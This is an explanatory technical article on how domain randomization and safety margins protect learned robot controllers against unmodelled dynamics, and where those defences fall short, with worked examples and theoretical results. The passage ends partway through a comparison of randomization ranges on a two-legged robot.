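# Domain randomization and safety margins as defences against unmodelled dynamics in learned robot controllers, and their limits

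## What are unmodelled dynamics, and why do they endanger a learned controller?

A learned robot controller is a program, usually a neural network, that turns sensor readings into motor commands and is trained rather than programmed with hand-written rules. Most of that training happens in simulation, where the controller can make many attempts and a fall breaks nothing. The real robot then encounters friction, loads and flexing parts that the simulator omits or models inaccurately. Engineers call these effects unmodelled dynamics and commonly use two defences against them. Domain randomization trains one controller across many simulators whose physical parameters vary at random, in the hope that the real robot will behave like one more variation. Safety margins keep the robot further from its limits than its model requires, so that an error in the model uses up spare room instead of causing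 a collision or a fall.

### From simulator to robot

The learned part of the controller is its policy, a rule that maps what the robot senses, and sometimes its recent history, to an action. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy for TOCABI, a humanoid robot that is 180 cm tall and weighs 100 kg. The policy takes 47 numbers as input, including joint angles, joint speeds and the direction of gravity, and sends commands to 12 leg joints 125 times a second.

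A simulator computes what happens after each command. In *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021) write this as P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, ξ), the probability of reaching the next state sₜ₊₁ given the current state sₜ, the action aₜ and a list of physical parameters ξ. These parameters include masses, friction coefficients and time delays, and joint stiffness if the simulator has flexible joints.

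Reinforcement learning then finds a policy by trial and error. The policy receives a reward r at each step, for instance for forward progress, and the training algorithm adjusts it to raise the expected total E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)], where the discount factor γ, a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. This total is calculated entirely in simulation, so, as Muratore and colleagues point out, training can favour behaviour that exploits features of the simulator that the real world lacks.

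The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a policy behaves in simulation and on the robot. Writers use the term loosely, and *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), splits it in two. The "reality gap" is the difference between the simulated and real environments. The "performance gap" is the difference in expected reward that one policy π earns in each, |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|. The performance gap is closer to what the robot's owner cares about. A crude simulator can still yield a good policy if the policy tolerates the differences, which is the premise of domain randomization. But the performance gap compares average rewards, and a small gap is no evidence of safety unless the reward accounts for every limit the robot must respect.

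Muratore and colleagues note that simulators often understate friction, so the resulting commands may be too weak to move the real robot at all. That failure is harmless, but errors in estimated parameters are worse because they can make the motion unstable. The policy corrects each deviation with a force that suited the simulated robot. If the real robot responds more strongly or later, the correction overshoots, and the next one may too. Aljalbout and colleagues explain that a drop in battery voltage lowers the maximum torque the motors can deliver, an effect that simulators rarely include. A robot moving near its physical limits then lacks the force for a recovery that worked in training.

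### Wrong values and missing effects

Suppose the simulator gives a robot arm a 2 kg forearm, but the real forearm weighs 2.5 kg. The simulator's equations are correct except for the value of the mass. This is parametric mismatch, and entering the correct mass removes it.

Now suppose the simulator treats the elbow as perfectly rigid, while the real elbow has a gearbox that twists like a spring under load. The motor and the forearm can then sit at slightly different angles, and the forearm can keep swinging after the motor has stopped. A rigid model has no variable for that difference in angle, so no choice of mass or friction reproduces the swing. Shi's lecture *Sim2Real Robot Learning* calls this kind of structural mismatch non-parametric and gives drone aerodynamics and tyre behaviour as other examples. Whether an error is structural or parametric depends on the simulator. Once an engineer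 adds a spring to the simulated elbow, a wrong stiffness becomes a parametric error.

Cha and colleagues change the parameters in the simulator's equations of motion from their nominal values to ξ and group all the resulting differences into one term. The equations then describe the nominal robot with an extra joint torque τ(s, ξ), which depends on the robot's state and the parameters. Randomizing the parameters is therefore equivalent to adding torques from a family of functions fixed by the simulator's equations, and it cannot produce torques outside that family. For example, many simplified motor models cannot produce the hysteresis of a harmonic drive, a compact gear whose resistance depends on how it reached its present position. Even when the equations allow an effect, the software may not let engineers vary it. Contact softness, for example, often cannot be changed during training.

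From this, Cha and colleagues conclude that successful transfer requires the real discrepancy to lie inside the family. That condition is too strict, since a policy may tolerate an effect that resembles one it trained on. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) states more loosely that randomization can help when the real system falls within or near the training variations, but that it guarantees nothing about arbitrary conditions.

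*How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (2026) identifies unmodelled friction, latency, contact and backlash (the free play between gear teeth) as the dominant source of error in real transfers, and says that fitting masses and lengths cannot remove it. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, because the paper's experiments used a second simulator with the same equations in place of a real robot. The survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) similarly treats errors in a robot's geometry and calibration as often reducible, and errors in compliance (the give in joints and links), friction and contact as harder to eliminate.

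### Structured and unstructured uncertainty

Robust control, the branch of engineering that designs one fixed controller for a set of possible systems, has its own terms for model error. These terms describe what the designer knows about the error, whereas parametric and structural mismatch describe what is wrong with the model.

Schuster's lecture notes, *Uncertainty and Robustness for SISO Systems* (2020), use "structured uncertainty" as another name for parametric uncertainty. The designer trusts the equations and gives each uncertain parameter an interval of possible values, so any error is confined to known parameters. For example, an uncertain mass is written as m = m₀(1 + rΔ), where m₀ is the middle of the interval, r is its half-width as a fraction of m₀, and Δ is any number from −1 to 1.

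Unstructured uncertainty gives up both. The designer writes the real system's response at each frequency as G(1 + wΔ), where G is the model's response, w sets the largest relative error at that frequency, and Δ is an unknown stable response of size at most 1. Nothing ties Δ to a mass, a delay or a loose gear. The course text *Uncertainty (in) modelling* recommends this form for effects that no change of physical parameters explains, such as a missing vibration. (It also uses "structured" for a model with several separate Δs, each at a known place, so the word does not always mean "parametric".)

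A designer may still choose an unstructured bound for an error that is purely parametric. *A Simple Robust MPC for Linear Systems with Parametric and Additive Uncertainty* (2021) does so for model predictive control, in which the controller repeatedly plans a few steps ahead with a model. The model's matrices contain errors ΔA and ΔB, which multiply the state x and the input u, and an outside disturbance w acts as well. The method adds them together,

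w̃ = ΔA·x + ΔB·u + w,

and then replaces the sum with a single number, an upper bound on its size computed from the largest state and input the constraints allow. After that step the controller has no way to tell a wrong mass from a gust of wind. It also reserves room for the largest state even when the actual state is small and ΔA·x is close to nothing.

Engineers accept this loss partly because of the mathematics. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) notes that unstructured uncertainty has a complete and simple theory of robust stability, and that such a description can also cover parametric errors, with some conservatism. Schuster gives an example of this conservatism. A standard tuning rule gave a controller gain of 1.13, which made one extreme version of the controlled process unstable. The test based on the error bound required a gain of 0.31, although the extreme process would have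 stayed stable up to 0.58. The gain had to be lower because the bound also allowed other processes, with errors of the same size but worse timing, and the controller had to keep all of them stable.

Domain randomization trains a policy in a structured family of simulators, since each draw fixes a definite mass, friction coefficient and delay, but the policy may receive none of those values. Shi contrasts a policy π(x), which acts on the robot's state alone, with π(x, e), which also takes the physical parameters e, and observes that e is often unknown on the real robot. For π(x), the same posture and command lead to a spread of outcomes, and from its input the policy cannot distinguish a heavy leg from a slippery floor. Training favours actions that do well on average over that spread, whereas robust control, in Matni's (2025) comparison, guards against the worst case.

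The spread is still less arbitrary than an unstructured bound, which admits any sequence of errors below a certain size. A leg that is heavy at the start of a simulated run stays heavy to the end, so its earlier motion gives evidence of its weight. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) remark in *Physical AI* that a camera image can leave an object's mass and friction uncertain, but a small push can reveal how the object responds to force. A history-dependent policy, which uses past observations and actions, can use such evidence to partly recover the parameters that π(x) lacks.

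### Cost budgets and hard limits

Researchers usually state the safety side of the problem as a constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the present state and action. The constrained version adds a cost c(s, a) for undesirable events and a budget d. The task is to choose the policy π that will

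maximize E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d.

The goal is to earn as much reward as possible on average while keeping the average total cost within the budget. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated running robot that earns reward for moving forward and incurs a cost of 1 at each step where its speed exceeds 3.2096 metres per second.

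Such a budget limits an average but doesn't rule out any single event. If d is 10 and costs are not discounted, a policy that breaks the speed limit ten times in every run meets the constraint, and so does one that breaks it a hundred times in one run out of ten and never in the others. This may be acceptable for motor heating, since a motor can often survive a brief excess, but not for a fall down a staircase.

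A hard limit applies at every step. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, writes it as h(s, a) ≤ 0 and excludes any action that violates it, whatever the reward. Chance constraints, one intermediate form, cap the probability of a violation. Coursey and colleagues deliberately study constraints that hold only in expectation, so a good score in their tests does not show that a robot never violated a constraint. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, suggest counting the violations of each constraint separately, which at least keeps a total from hiding a rare, serious violation.

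Unmodelled dynamics undermine both cost budgets and hard limits. The budget constrains the average cost over the simulator's transitions, so a policy with an average cost of 8 in simulation may have a cost of 40 on hardware. To enforce a hard limit, a controller commonly uses a model to predict the consequences of an action, and if the model is wrong, the controller can allow an action that breaks the limit.

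### Parameters that change during operation

Some unknown parameters stay constant. An engineer may be unsure of the exact mass of a robot's forearm as it left the factory, but further measurements reduce the uncertainty, and a controller tuned to the right value stays tuned. Other parameters change while the robot works, which is called non-stationarity. Tomashevskiy represents it by letting the transition probabilities depend on a context κₜ that varies with time.

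Wear, a wet floor and a picked-up load all change a robot's dynamics, but at different speeds. A gear loosens over months, which leaves time to recalibrate the robot between shifts. A walking robot can pass from dry tiles to wet ones in one step. Picking up a load changes the dynamics almost as abruptly, but the robot's own grasp causes the change, so its timing is predictable even if the weight is unknown. Robots often lack sensors for wear, friction or load. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues observe that hidden wear then appears as dynamics that drift over time, while hidden differences between robots look like randomness.

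Domain randomization usually addresses parameters that are unknown but fixed. Muratore and colleagues report that most methods draw the parameters once, at the start of each simulated run, and that this practice has no rigorous theoretical justification. Redrawing them at every step would greatly increase the variance and typically require rebuilding the simulation each time. A policy trained with one draw per run has therefore been trained on dry floors and wet floors, but perhaps never on a floor that became wet during the run. Training also normally stops once the policy is on the robot. Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025) write in *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that engineers freeze the policy at deployment because the learning process is unstable and involves trying potentially unsafe actions. A frozen policy can still react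 to change if its inputs include recent history, but the rule by which it reacts stays the same.

In *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Tomashevskiy argues that a safety constraint fixed at design time can also become unsafe or needlessly strict as conditions change. A stopping distance chosen for dry concrete is too short on a wet floor and longer than necessary on rubber matting. Even a correct revision to the constraint may come too late if the floor changes faster than the controller can adapt.

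These difficulties motivate two claims about domain randomization and safety margins. The first is that neither defence represents why the dynamics changed, so a worn gear and a heavy load produce the same response whenever they disturb the motion in similar ways. History-dependent policies are the obvious challenge to this claim. The second is that neither defence anticipates changes in the shape of the safe region, the set of states from which the robot can still avoid breaking a limit. Water on the floor, for example, changes the region's shape as well as its size because it increases stopping distance more for a fast robot than for a slow one. Whether the second claim holds for margins depends on how engineers build them, since some methods set aside the same distance everywhere and others, such as control barrier functions, restrict how quickly the robot may approach the boundary.

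## How does domain randomization make a controller robust, and when is that guaranteed?

Domain randomization varies the simulated mass and friction from run to run, so a policy that relies on one exact set of values loses reward in most runs. Training therefore favours behaviour that works across the whole set of simulators. How well this protects the real robot depends mainly on which simulated robots the policy trains on and whether it can use its own recent history.

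### The training procedure

An engineer first decides which physical parameters to vary. Muratore and colleagues recommend starting with a few that prior knowledge suggests are important, because the effort of evaluating a policy over all combinations grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Some parameters don't affect the task at all, such as the mass of an idealized rolling ball, while others, such as the length of a pendulum that must be balanced, matter a great deal. Researchers working on walking robots emphasize terrain and ground contact, while drones benefit from simulated gusts of wind.

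Each parameter then gets a randomization range, and usually every value in the range is equally likely. Together the ranges define a distribution p(ξ) over the list of parameters ξ. Training repeats three steps:

1. At the start of an episode (one simulated run), draw ξ from p(ξ) and set up the simulator with those values.
2. Run the current policy to the end of the episode, adding noise to the sensor readings, delays to the motor commands and occasional pushes.
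3. After a batch of episodes, adjust the policy to raise its average total reward.

The aim is to find the policy π that will

maximize E_ξ∼p(ξ) [ E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] ].

The inner expectation is the ordinary reinforcement learning objective for one simulator with parameters ξ. Domain randomization adds only the outer expectation, which averages over simulators.

Muratore and colleagues warn that noise far below the precision of the robot's state estimates has no effect, and that too much noise makes learning fail. They suggest starting from a statistical analysis of the real sensor signals. The sampled parameters should also be physically plausible. Very low masses produce equations that are hard to solve numerically, and a negative mass can crash the simulation. Sampling the logarithm of the mass guarantees that the mass is positive.

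For a sense of scale, Zeng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots*, trained a policy for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, using these ranges:

| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Static friction coefficient | 0.3 to 1.6 |
| Dynamic friction coefficient | 0.3 to 1.2 |
| Error in each joint's default angle | ±0.01 rad |
| Shift in the base's centre of mass | ±2.5 cm forward, ±5 cm sideways and vertically |
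| Extra mass on the hands | 0 to 1 kg |
| Push, as a change in body velocity | up to 0.5 m/s horizontally, 0.2 m/s vertically |

The friction ranges are wide, with the highest static value more than five times the lowest. The extra hand mass allows for different hands. But the list has no range for joint flexibility, motor delay or sensor noise, so the policy's tolerance of errors in those quantities can only come from the pushes or from chance.

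Zeng and colleagues also draw the physical parameters once, at the start of training, rather than in every episode as is usual. They ran 8,192 simulated robots on each graphics processor and used up to 64 processors, so their largest runs had more than half a million separate draws. Each robot keeps the same friction throughout training, but the policy trains on all the robots, so fixing the parameters matters less than it might seem.

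### From noisy sensors to random physics

Domain randomization predates its name. Muratore and colleagues trace its roots to the Monte Carlo method of repeated random sampling, which Metropolis and Ulam described in 1949. In 1992 the roboticist Rodney Brooks warned about controllers that come to depend on effects found only in simulation. In 1995 Jakobi and colleagues added random noise to simulated sensors and motors and achieved what was arguably the first transfer of a controller from simulation to a robot. Two years later Jakobi argued that a controller that stayed reliable under such noise would transfer no matter how inaccurate the simulator was, a far stronger claim than anything researchers have since proved.

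Recent methods vary the simulator's parameters as well. Tobin and colleagues introduced the term domain randomization in 2017 for varying the appearance of simulated images, and Peng and colleagues applied the method to dynamics in 2018. That same year, OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn objects in its fingers. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) reports that OpenAI drew parameters such as surface friction and joint damping uniformly from continuous intervals, varied the object's appearance, and gave the policy a memory. OpenAI's follow-up system in 2019, which solved a Rubik's cube, expanded the ranges automatically as the policy improved.

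### An example with one unknown number

Suppose a robot has a single coordinate x, its distance from where it should be, and a single command u. The command moves the robot by an uncertain amount:

x′ = x + bu.

Here x′ is the next position and b is the effect of one unit of command. A heavier load might reduce b. The policy is a fixed gain k, so u = −kx and x′ = (1 − bk)x. b is 0.5 in half of the training simulators and 1.5 in the other half.

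Starting from x = 1, the average squared error after one step is

½[(1 − 0.5k)² + (1 − 1.5k)²] = 1 − 2k + 1.25k²,

which is smallest at k = 0.8. This is the gain that domain randomization would find if the reward were the negative squared error after one step. It leaves an error of 0.6 on the weakly responding robot and −0.2 on the strongly responding one, for an average squared error of 0.2.

A designer who cares about the worst case chooses k = 1, which leaves errors of 0.5 and −0.5. The average squared error rises to 0.25, but the largest squared error falls from 0.36 to 0.25. Minimizing the average can leave one robot with a poor result because a very good result on the other offsets it. The worst-case design prevents this but performs somewhat worse on average.

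Both policies are unstable on a robot with b = 3, which is outside the training range. With k = 0.8, each step multiplies the error by −1.4, so it runs 1, −1.4, 1.96, −2.74 and keeps growing. With k = 1, the error doubles in size at every step. The averaged gain is stable for any b below 2.5, and the worst-case gain for any b below 2. Both therefore tolerate some robots beyond the training range, but this tolerance is a by-product of the design, and here the worst-case gain has less of it.

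Robustness also depends on how heavily the reward penalizes failure. A walking robot might earn up to 1 point per step over 1,000 steps. One gait earns the full 1,000 points in 99% of the simulators and falls at once in the rest, for an average of 990. A more careful gait never falls but earns 980. Training to maximize the average therefore selects the first gait. If a fall carried an unlimited penalty, the first gait's average would be infinitely bad and training would select the careful one. Theorems that guarantee stability from averaging rely on such an unlimited penalty, but most robot training limits the penalty for falling.

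### What memory adds

A policy that stores its previous position and command can do better than any fixed gain. After one step it has enough information to calculate

b = (x₁ − x₀) / u₀.

Suppose it starts at x₀ = 1 with the command u₀ = −0.8. If it arrives at 0.6, b must be 0.5, and the command −1.2 removes the remaining error. If it arrives at −0.2, b is 1.5, and a command of about 0.13 does the same.

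A policy with memory can solve problems that no fixed gain can. Suppose the engineer doesn't know which way the motor turns, so b might be either 1 or −1. Every gain that stabilizes one robot makes the other diverge, but a policy with memory can try a small movement, check the direction, and then correct the error.

This is why a history-dependent policy, π(aₜ | s₁, a₁, …, sₜ), is more appealing than one that depends only on the current state, π(aₜ | sₜ). The policy may be a recurrent network, which carries an internal summary from one step to the next, or a network that receives a window of recent states and actions, as in Zeng and colleagues' humanoid. Nobody has to program the formula for b. If robots with different b need different commands, a policy that extracts the difference from its history earns more reward, so training can find such a policy. Other methods, such as Rapid Motor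 Adaptation for legged robots, train a separate part of the controller to make the estimate.

A trained estimate works over a narrower range of b than the formula does. The formula still works when b = 3, because the equation behind it still holds. A network trained only on b = 0.5 and b = 1.5 only had to tell those two values apart. If it treats a robot with b = 3 as one with b = 1.5, the error swings between −1.4 and 1.4 and never shrinks.

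Sensor noise also limits how accurately b can be estimated. If each position reading can be wrong by 0.1 and the command is also 0.1, the estimate can be wrong by as much as 2. Large movements provide more information about a robot's dynamics than small ones, which is a problem when the robot must move cautiously because those dynamics are uncertain.

### Performance guarantees for policies with memory

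Chen and colleagues formalized this reasoning in theorems. They model domain randomization as a latent Markov decision process, a set of M possible systems, one of which is drawn at random at the start of each episode. The policy observes the state but not which system it is in. The best policy therefore generally depends on history, which provides evidence about the hidden system, whereas an ordinary Markov decision process has an optimal policy that needs only the current state.

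They measure success on the real system by

Gap(π) = V*(real) − V^π(real),

where V^π is the expected total reward of the trained policy over H steps and V* is that of the best policy designed for the real system. Chen and colleagues call this the sim-to-real gap, but it compares two policies on one robot rather than one policy in two environments, so "loss" is a clearer name. Each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, so the loss can never exceed H.

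The smallest loss arises when the simulators are easy to tell apart. Chen and colleagues require that for any two of them there is at least one state and action at which the probabilities of the next state differ by at least δ. The loss is then at most of order

D M³ log(MH) log²(SMH/δ) / δ⁴,

where S is the number of states and D, the diameter, bounds the expected number of steps needed to get from any state to any other. As a function of H alone, this grows like log³H, so the loss per step soon becomes tiny. In 2025 Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, improved the dependence on H to a single logarithm.

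If some simulators may be nearly identical, the bound becomes D√(M³H log(MH)), which grows roughly like √H. If the run is four times as long, the bound on the total loss roughly doubles and the bound on the loss per step roughly halves. Chen and colleagues also proved that in this setting every policy, with or without memory, has a loss of order √H in at least some cases. Without memory, the loss can grow in proportion to H, because the policy can't use earlier observations to identify the robot it controls.

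The proof shows where the protection comes from. Chen and colleagues construct a comparison policy that tries informative actions, rules out simulators that fit the results badly, and then acts as the best policy for the remaining one. Suppose this policy loses at most C in every simulator. Domain randomization finds the policy with the best average, so its losses across the M simulators add up to at most MC. None of those losses can be negative, and so the loss in the one simulator that matches the real robot is at most MC as well. (When simulators may be nearly identical, the comparison policy instead keeps learning as it goes, but the rest of the argument is the same.)

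The factor M arises because the policy is chosen for its average performance across the simulators. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a safe action always earns ½, while a second action earns 1 in one simulator and less than ½ in all the others. If there are enough of those other simulators, the policy with the best average never tries the second action, even once. If the real robot matches the simulator where the second action earns 1, the policy loses ½ at every step, and its memory doesn't help because it never collects evidence about that action.

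Real randomization ranges are continuous and contain infinitely many simulators, so M can't appear in the bound. Chen and colleagues partly replace M by dividing the bound by the probability that a random draw lands close to the real robot. They also assume that the policy performs similarly on similar robots. If "close" means within a window one-tenth as wide as the range for each of five independent parameters, the probability is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, and the bound grows by a factor of 100,000.

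For practical run lengths, the bounds are too loose to certify a robot. For example, with 100 simulators, a diameter of 50 steps and a policy that acts 50 times a second, the √H bound drops below H, the worst possible loss, only after about 47 years of continuous operation, if the theorem's unspecified constant equals 1. The theorems are more useful for understanding why randomization with memory can work, and which conditions it needs, than for predicting how well it will work on a given robot.

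### Do real robots meet the conditions?

All of these results assume that one of the simulators is the real system or, in the continuous case, that the real system belongs to the randomized family and has close neighbours in it. Calibration makes this assumption more plausible when the mismatch is parametric. Chen and colleagues describe calibration as the usual preparation, in which engineers build a simulator close to the robot and measure its parameters so that the randomized versions can cover the remaining error. If the mismatch is structural, the assumption fails and the theorems do not apply.

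They also assume that the hidden system stays the same for the whole episode. In the scalar robot example, a policy that has correctly found b = 0.5 uses the gain 2. If b then changes to 1.5 and a push moves the robot to x = 1, the policy responds with u = −2 and the robot lands at −2, twice as far from zero. A policy that recalculates b from its latest step recovers on the next step, but one that keeps its first estimate doubles the error at every step.

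Chen and colleagues' comparison policy for distinguishable simulators never reconsiders a simulator that it has ruled out. A trained policy need not work that way, but training with one simulator drawn per episode doesn't reward it for continuing to check. After a thousand steps on a dry floor, the floor will most likely stay dry under the training distribution. An engineer could include floors that change during an episode, and the policy could then use memory to detect the change, but the theorems address a different training problem.

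The bounded-diameter assumption requires that the robot can get from any state to any other. Chen and colleagues consider this natural for many tasks, such as controlling a mechanical arm, which can return to any position in a short time. It is much less natural for a robot that can break itself, fall down a staircase or drop a glass. Their counterexample has M possible first actions, one leading to permanent reward and the rest to permanent failure. The right action differs between the simulators, and no earlier observation reveals it. Even the best policy can do no better than choosing at random, so its expected loss is about (1 − 1/M)H, which is proportional to H.

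No other training method could do better than domain randomization in this example with the same information. But memory helps only if the robot survives long enough to use it. In the scalar case, the robot took one bad step after b changed. If a wall had stood at −1.5, the robot would have hit it before correcting its estimate. The theorems bound lost reward, but they don't establish whether randomized training keeps a robot within its safety limits.

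Finally, Chen and colleagues assume that training finds the policy with the highest possible average performance. Neural network training doesn't guarantee this, so a real policy can fall short of the guarantee even when the robot meets every condition.

### Randomization and robust control with limited data

Stronger results exist for simpler systems. In linear quadratic control, the next state is a linear function of the present state and command plus random noise, xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + wₜ, and the cost is a weighted sum of squared states and commands. The controller has no memory and computes each command by multiplying the present state by a fixed gain. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examines how well such a controller performs when engineers must estimate A and B from N experiments on the real system.

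They compared three ways of using the estimate. Certainty equivalence treats it as exact and computes the best gain for it. Robust control builds a confidence region around the estimate and picks the gain that minimizes the worst-case excess cost over that region. Domain randomization samples systems uniformly from the same region and picks the gain that minimizes their average cost. As N grows, the estimate improves and the region shrinks, so domain randomization samples from a narrower range.

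With little data, a controller designed for the estimated system can fail to stabilize the true one. In one of Fujinami and colleagues' examples, the true system multiplies its state by 1.05 at every step, so it is slightly unstable, while the estimate is 1.01. The gain computed from the estimate, −0.0424, would stabilize the estimated system, but the true system's state still grows by a factor of 1.0076 per step. Robust control over an interval that contains 1.05 must produce a gain that stabilizes the true system, because the worst-case objective it minimizes would otherwise be infinite.

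With plenty of data the ranking changes. For both certainty equivalence and domain randomization, the excess cost eventually falls like

(1/N) · tr(G F⁻¹),

where G measures how strongly an error in each parameter raises the cost, and F measures how much one experiment reveals about the parameters. Earlier work had shown that no method can beat this rate. The bound for robust control is (1/N) · d · ‖G F⁻¹‖, with d the number of unknown parameters. In effect the trace adds up the separate contributions, while the robust bound charges every parameter as much as the most harmful one. If three parameters contribute 10, 1 and 1, the trace is 12 and the robust figure is 30. Fujinami and colleagues haven't proved that robust control must be this much worse, but their experiments agree with the ordering.

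Those experiments used a slightly unstable system with three state variables and 500 random repetitions. Both domain randomization and robust control stabilized it with fewer experiments than certainty equivalence. After an initial period, domain randomization improved faster than robust control and caught up with certainty equivalence. Domain randomization also beat certainty equivalence on a simulated pendulum, a nonlinear system, when data were scarce.

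Theory supports the low-data advantage of robust control, but only experiments support that of domain randomization, and its proved minimum amount of data is larger than for certainty equivalence. Fujinami and colleagues explain that when the range is wide, they can't rule out a controller that does very well on most sampled systems but very badly near the true one. This is the same weakness of averaging, even though every system here is linear and the true one lies inside the range with high probability. They leave open what happens when the model has the wrong form, although tolerance of such errors is a main reason roboticists use randomization.

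The controller can also be hard to compute, because a gain that fails to stabilize even one sampled system has infinite average cost, and the usual optimization has no slope to follow there. Fujinami and colleagues' algorithm leaves out the systems that the current gain doesn't stabilize, and it has no convergence guarantee. In *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems*, Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie (2026) instead start from a gain that stabilizes every sampled system, and every later gain does too. In each round, they compute the current gain's cost on each system, solve one equation for an improved common gain, and move only part of the way towards it.

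They proved that a small enough move keeps every sampled system stable and lowers the average cost. They also assume that the cost has no flat places away from its minimum, a condition called gradient dominance. Under this assumption, the excess over the minimum cost shrinks by at least a constant factor in each round. They tested the method on an inverted pendulum, using 50 sampled systems in which the mass and length each varied by up to 25%.

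This guarantee requires a single gain that stabilizes all the systems, and no such gain exists for the motor of unknown direction. It also covers only the 50 sampled pendulums, so a real pendulum that falls between the samples could in principle still be unstable. Randomized training of neural networks, however, ordinarily doesn't guarantee stability even for the sampled systems.

### Fitting the distribution to recordings

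Fujinami and colleagues centre their range on data from the real system. Offline domain randomization does the same for more general simulators. It looks for the distribution over ξ that makes a fixed set of recorded transitions (state, action, next state) most probable, then trains the policy on simulators drawn from that distribution. This is safer than adjusting the ranges through repeated trials on hardware, because the robot doesn't have to run half-trained policies.

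Fickinger and colleagues study the version in which the distribution is Gaussian, with mean μ and covariance Σ. The method chooses μ and Σ to maximize

Σᵢ log E_ξ∼N(μ,Σ) [ P(s′ᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ, ξ) ],

where i numbers the recordings. They proved that as the number of recordings grows, μ converges in probability to the true parameters and Σ converges to zero. With an extra smoothness condition the convergence is almost sure, which means that the sequence of estimates itself settles on the truth with probability one.

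The recordings must contain information about the parameters being estimated. In the scalar example, a robot that never receives a command produces no information about b, however long it runs. Fickinger and colleagues showed that when the recordings are incomplete in this way, the method converges to the set of distributions that fit them equally well, with no way to identify the correct one. If the real system lies outside the simulator family, the method converges to the best statistical fit within the family. A model that fits the recordings well can still be inaccurate for movements they don't contain.

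As the amount of data grows, the spread of the randomized parameters shrinks to zero, so in the limit the method trains on one exactly calibrated simulator. This is ideal if the uncertainty came only from a shortage of measurements. But the theorem assumes that one fixed set of parameters generated all the recordings, and the resulting policy has no practice with any others. For example, given unlimited recordings from a dry warehouse, the policy would never train on a wet floor. An engineer who expects conditions to change therefore has a reason to randomize over a wider range than the data support.

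Consistency also describes only what happens as the number of recordings grows without bound, so it doesn't establish how many are enough. The practical case rests on experiments. Fickinger and colleagues cite DROPO, a method by Tiboni and colleagues that fits both the mean and the covariance, as having transferred better than uniform randomization on standard benchmarks.

### Many simulated objects under one action

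A controller with memory needs time to adapt, and some tasks allow very little. In *Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to catch a ball on a flat plate, where a small error in timing or tilt makes the ball bounce or roll off. They argue that methods that adapt during operation are poorly suited to a task that demands reactions within milliseconds, so they instead changed what happens within each training episode.

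Ordinary domain randomization would simulate one ball per episode, with a randomly drawn radius, friction and bounciness. Ren and colleagues simulate N balls together and call them a domain-randomized instance set. The balls start from the same position and velocity but have different properties, and they pass through one another. At each step the policy receives a summary of all their positions and velocities and chooses one movement of the plate, which applies to every ball. The reward is the average over the N balls. With N = 1, the objective is the same as in ordinary domain randomization.

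The effect of a shared action can be seen with two copies of the scalar robot, with b equal to 0.5 and 1.5, both starting at x = 1. After the shared command −0.8 they are at 0.6 and −0.2. Ordinary training would now give each copy its own command. With a shared command, any push that brings one copy closer to zero moves the other away, and the command with the least average squared error is zero. Because the policy can't tailor its later actions to each copy, it learns to prefer first actions whose outcome depends little on the unknown property.

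On the real robot, the policy receives a set containing only one ball. The policy reacts to that ball's observed position and velocity but doesn't infer the ball's properties from its history. Ren and colleagues prove that their procedure propagates a finite sample of the possible states exactly through the simulator's equations. The result is exact only relative to the simulator, and the calculation holds each ball's properties constant throughout the episode.

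In simulation, the sets helped most clearly when the ball's position and velocity readings were noisy. At twice the baseline noise, a policy trained on single balls in 128 parallel simulations succeeded in 55% of attempts. Running 50 times as many single-ball simulations raised this to 73%. Training on sets of 50 balls, with the same total number of balls, raised it to 89% and used about a third as much graphics memory, so the extra balls alone don't explain the gain. Larger sets also did better on balls with bounciness coefficients of 0.7 to 0.8, above the training range of 0.4 to 0.7.

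The hardware test used four kinds of ball and three release ramps, with five attempts for each combination. A policy trained on sets of 200 balls caught 41 of 60. A policy trained on single balls caught 8, and a hand-written rule caught 3. The test didn't include a single-ball policy trained on as many balls, so the gap between the two policies partly reflects the amount of simulated experience.

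Ren and colleagues expect the method to work best when a task removes energy, as catching does, because the simulated balls tend to come to rest together. In throwing, small differences between the objects grow quickly until no single action suits them all. Ren and colleagues also warn that too much variation within a set can destabilize training, which limits how wide the ranges can be.

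## What happens when reality lies outside the randomization range, or the range is widened to include it?

The guarantees for domain randomization do not cover a robot that carries a heavier load, or walks on a more slippery floor, than any in the simulation. Engineers can widen the randomization range to include such cases, but a single policy must then work for a much more varied set of robots. In experiments, walking robots have failed with both narrow and wide ranges, though widening the range has sometimes solved the problem.

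### A heavy load and a slippery floor

In *Beyond Domain Randomization*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared narrow and wide ranges on TRON 1, a two-legged robot that weighs about 19 kg. It stands on point feet, which give it almost no area of support, so changes in weight or grip easily upset its balance. In one test the robot carried 15 kg on its torso, about 80% of its own weight. In the other, the floor had a friction coefficient of only 0.25. Dai and colleagues compared five methods:

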